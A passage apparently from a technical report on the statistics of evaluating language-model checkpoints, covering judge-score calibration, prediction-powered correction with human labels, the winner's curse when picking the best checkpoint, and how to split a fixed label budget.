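| Method | Biology (true difference 4.8) | Mathematics (true difference 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

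In both subjects, shared calibration made the comparison worse than using raw scores, because dividing by a small J magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models. In mathematics, the measured difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, so a check for equal judge quality would not have detected the problem.

Separate labels gave much better results, though the biology interval narrowly misses the true difference. Fiedler attributes such misses to poor judge quality. But with a useless judge, PPI++ uses only the average of the labels, which is unbiased, so an unlucky split between calibration and test questions may be part of the explanation.

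When checkpoints come from one training run, the judge's errors may grow during training, as they did with the weak judge in the rubric experiments. A calibrator fitted to early responses would then overrate the later ones.

### Choosing the best of several corrected estimates

A developer who distrusts the proxy ranking might label responses from every checkpoint, correct all the estimates and choose the checkpoint with the highest one. That checkpoint's estimate again tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, even though each corrected estimate is right on average. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the same problem with unbiased evaluations of treatment policies.

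Labels are scarce, so the bias can be larger than it was for proxy scores. Suppose the developer divides 2,400 labels equally among 20 checkpoints, and the calibrated score has a 0.7 correlation with the labels. Each checkpoint gets 120 labels, so its corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points even with unlimited proxy scores. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is 6.1 points too high on average.

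Suppose the developer instead fits a single calibrator to 250 labels from one checkpoint and applies it to 5,000 fresh prompts for each of the 20 checkpoints, with no separate corrections. For checkpoints with similar average scores, the calibrator's error shifts all the estimates by about the same amount, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The error specific to each checkpoint has a standard error of only 0.5 points. The shared shift doesn't affect which checkpoint is selected, so selection adds at most about 0.9 points of bias, while the interval needs to extend about 4.5 points on either side of the estimate.

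The shared calibrator may still be a poor choice despite this low bias, because the calculation leaves out the reward model's error specific to each checkpoint, which the developer has not measured.

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that comparing many policies increases the winner's curse. They suggest correcting for multiple comparisons and emphasizing comparisons specified in advance, and they leave selection-aware inference over large sets of policies to future work.

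### Combining label correction with selection correction

The existing selection methods could fill this gap, because they only need estimates that are approximately normal and a covariance matrix for their errors. The following construction combines published methods, but there is no published theorem for the whole procedure. The developer could estimate the covariances as follows:

1. Resample the prompts with replacement, keeping together every checkpoint's response, proxy score and label for the same prompt.
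2. Refit the calibrator and recalculate all the corrected estimates.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and calculate the covariance matrix of the results.

The matrix then reflects both the prompts that the checkpoints share and the calibrator they share. Each selection method would use it differently.

For simultaneous intervals, the developer sets the half-width by using this matrix in the simulation described earlier. With 120 labels per checkpoint and independent errors, the half-width is about 9.8 points.

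To compute a conditional interval, the developer can use the two-vector model of Andrews and colleagues with the corrected estimates as Y, and also as X if the developer selects by them. If the developer selects by proxy score and some prompts contribute to both the proxy scores and the corrected estimates, the developer also needs the covariances between them, and can estimate these with the same resampling.

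Correlated errors can also create a cut-off above the winner's estimate, whereas the earlier examples only had one below it. This can happen when an error in the winner's estimate tends to come with a larger error in a rival's selection score. The winner would then have lost if its estimate had been high enough, so the formula of Andrews and colleagues cuts off the distribution from above as well. A shared calibrator could have this effect if an error in its slope moves some estimates more than others.

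The developer draws a checkpoint with soft-max weights based on the corrected estimates, then computes the exact conditional interval of Bakshi and colleagues using the covariance matrix. Suppose errors are independent and β is fixed so that a lead of one standard error multiplies a checkpoint's odds of being drawn by 2.7. With 120 labels per checkpoint, the interval extends at most 9.7 points below the estimate and at most 6.4 points above it.

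The theory is simplest if the developer fits the calibrator on separate labels and then leaves it unchanged. Each corrected estimate is then the sum of two averages of independent, bounded terms, as in ordinary prediction-powered inference. The large-sample results of Andrews and colleagues and of Bakshi and colleagues should therefore apply directly if the number of checkpoints is fixed, labels are sampled at random for each checkpoint, and the covariance matrix is not close to singular.

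Refitting the calibrator on the same labels makes better use of them but leaves several conditions unproved. Bakshi and colleagues require each estimate to equal an average of independent terms plus a remainder. The remainder must vanish in large samples, and its exponential moments must be bounded so that it is almost never very large. They verify these conditions for a measure of feature importance when the prediction models are fitted on an independent sample, and say the result can be extended to cross-fitting. Nobody has verified them for the calibrator in Causal Judge Evaluation. Landesberg and Narayan note that the calibrator's lack of smoothness complicates formal guarantees even for their jackknife, which concerns one policy at a time.

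The resampled covariance matrix has also not been proved accurate enough when checkpoints are nearly tied. Near-identical checkpoints make this harder, because the variance of the difference between their estimates can be close to zero. Fifty labels per checkpoint may be too few for the normal approximation, particularly for conditional intervals, which depend on the tails of the distribution.

All three methods require labels for every checkpoint. If the developer has no labels for a checkpoint and the shared calibrator overestimates its performance, resampling cannot detect the error, because every resample contains the same error. The covariance matrix would then describe the noise around a wrong value.

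### Dividing a fixed number of labels

These combined methods are most useful when the labels already exist and the developer cannot collect more. A developer still planning how to use 2,400 labels has other options. The table compares three of them for 20 checkpoints whose true performance has a standard deviation of 2.24 points. It assumes unlimited proxy scores, a correlation of 0.7 between calibrated scores and labels, and independent errors. The gain is the chosen checkpoint's average lead in true performance over a typical checkpoint. This gain depends on ω/v, the spread of the reward-model errors relative to the spread of true performance.

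| Use of the labels | Gain if ω/v = 1 | Gain if ω/v = 2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,400 on the proxy winner | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | ±1.4 points |
| 120 on each checkpoint, choosing the highest corrected estimate | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | ±9.8 points (simultaneous) |
| 60 on each checkpoint to help choose, then 1,200 on the winner | 3.1 points | 2.4 points | ±2.0 points |

In the last row, the developer chooses by a weighted average of each checkpoint's proxy score and corrected estimate, with more weight on the more accurate one. The calculation assumes the developer knows the best weights, so the real gain would be a little smaller.

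When ω/v = 1, choosing by corrected estimates alone is worse than choosing by proxy score, although the corrected estimates are unbiased. With 120 labels, the correction replaces a reward-model error of about 2.2 points with a random error of about 3.3 points. The two errors would be equal at about 250 labels per checkpoint. When the reward model is less reliable, labels improve the choice more, and the third design gets most of that benefit while keeping enough fresh labels for a narrow interval.
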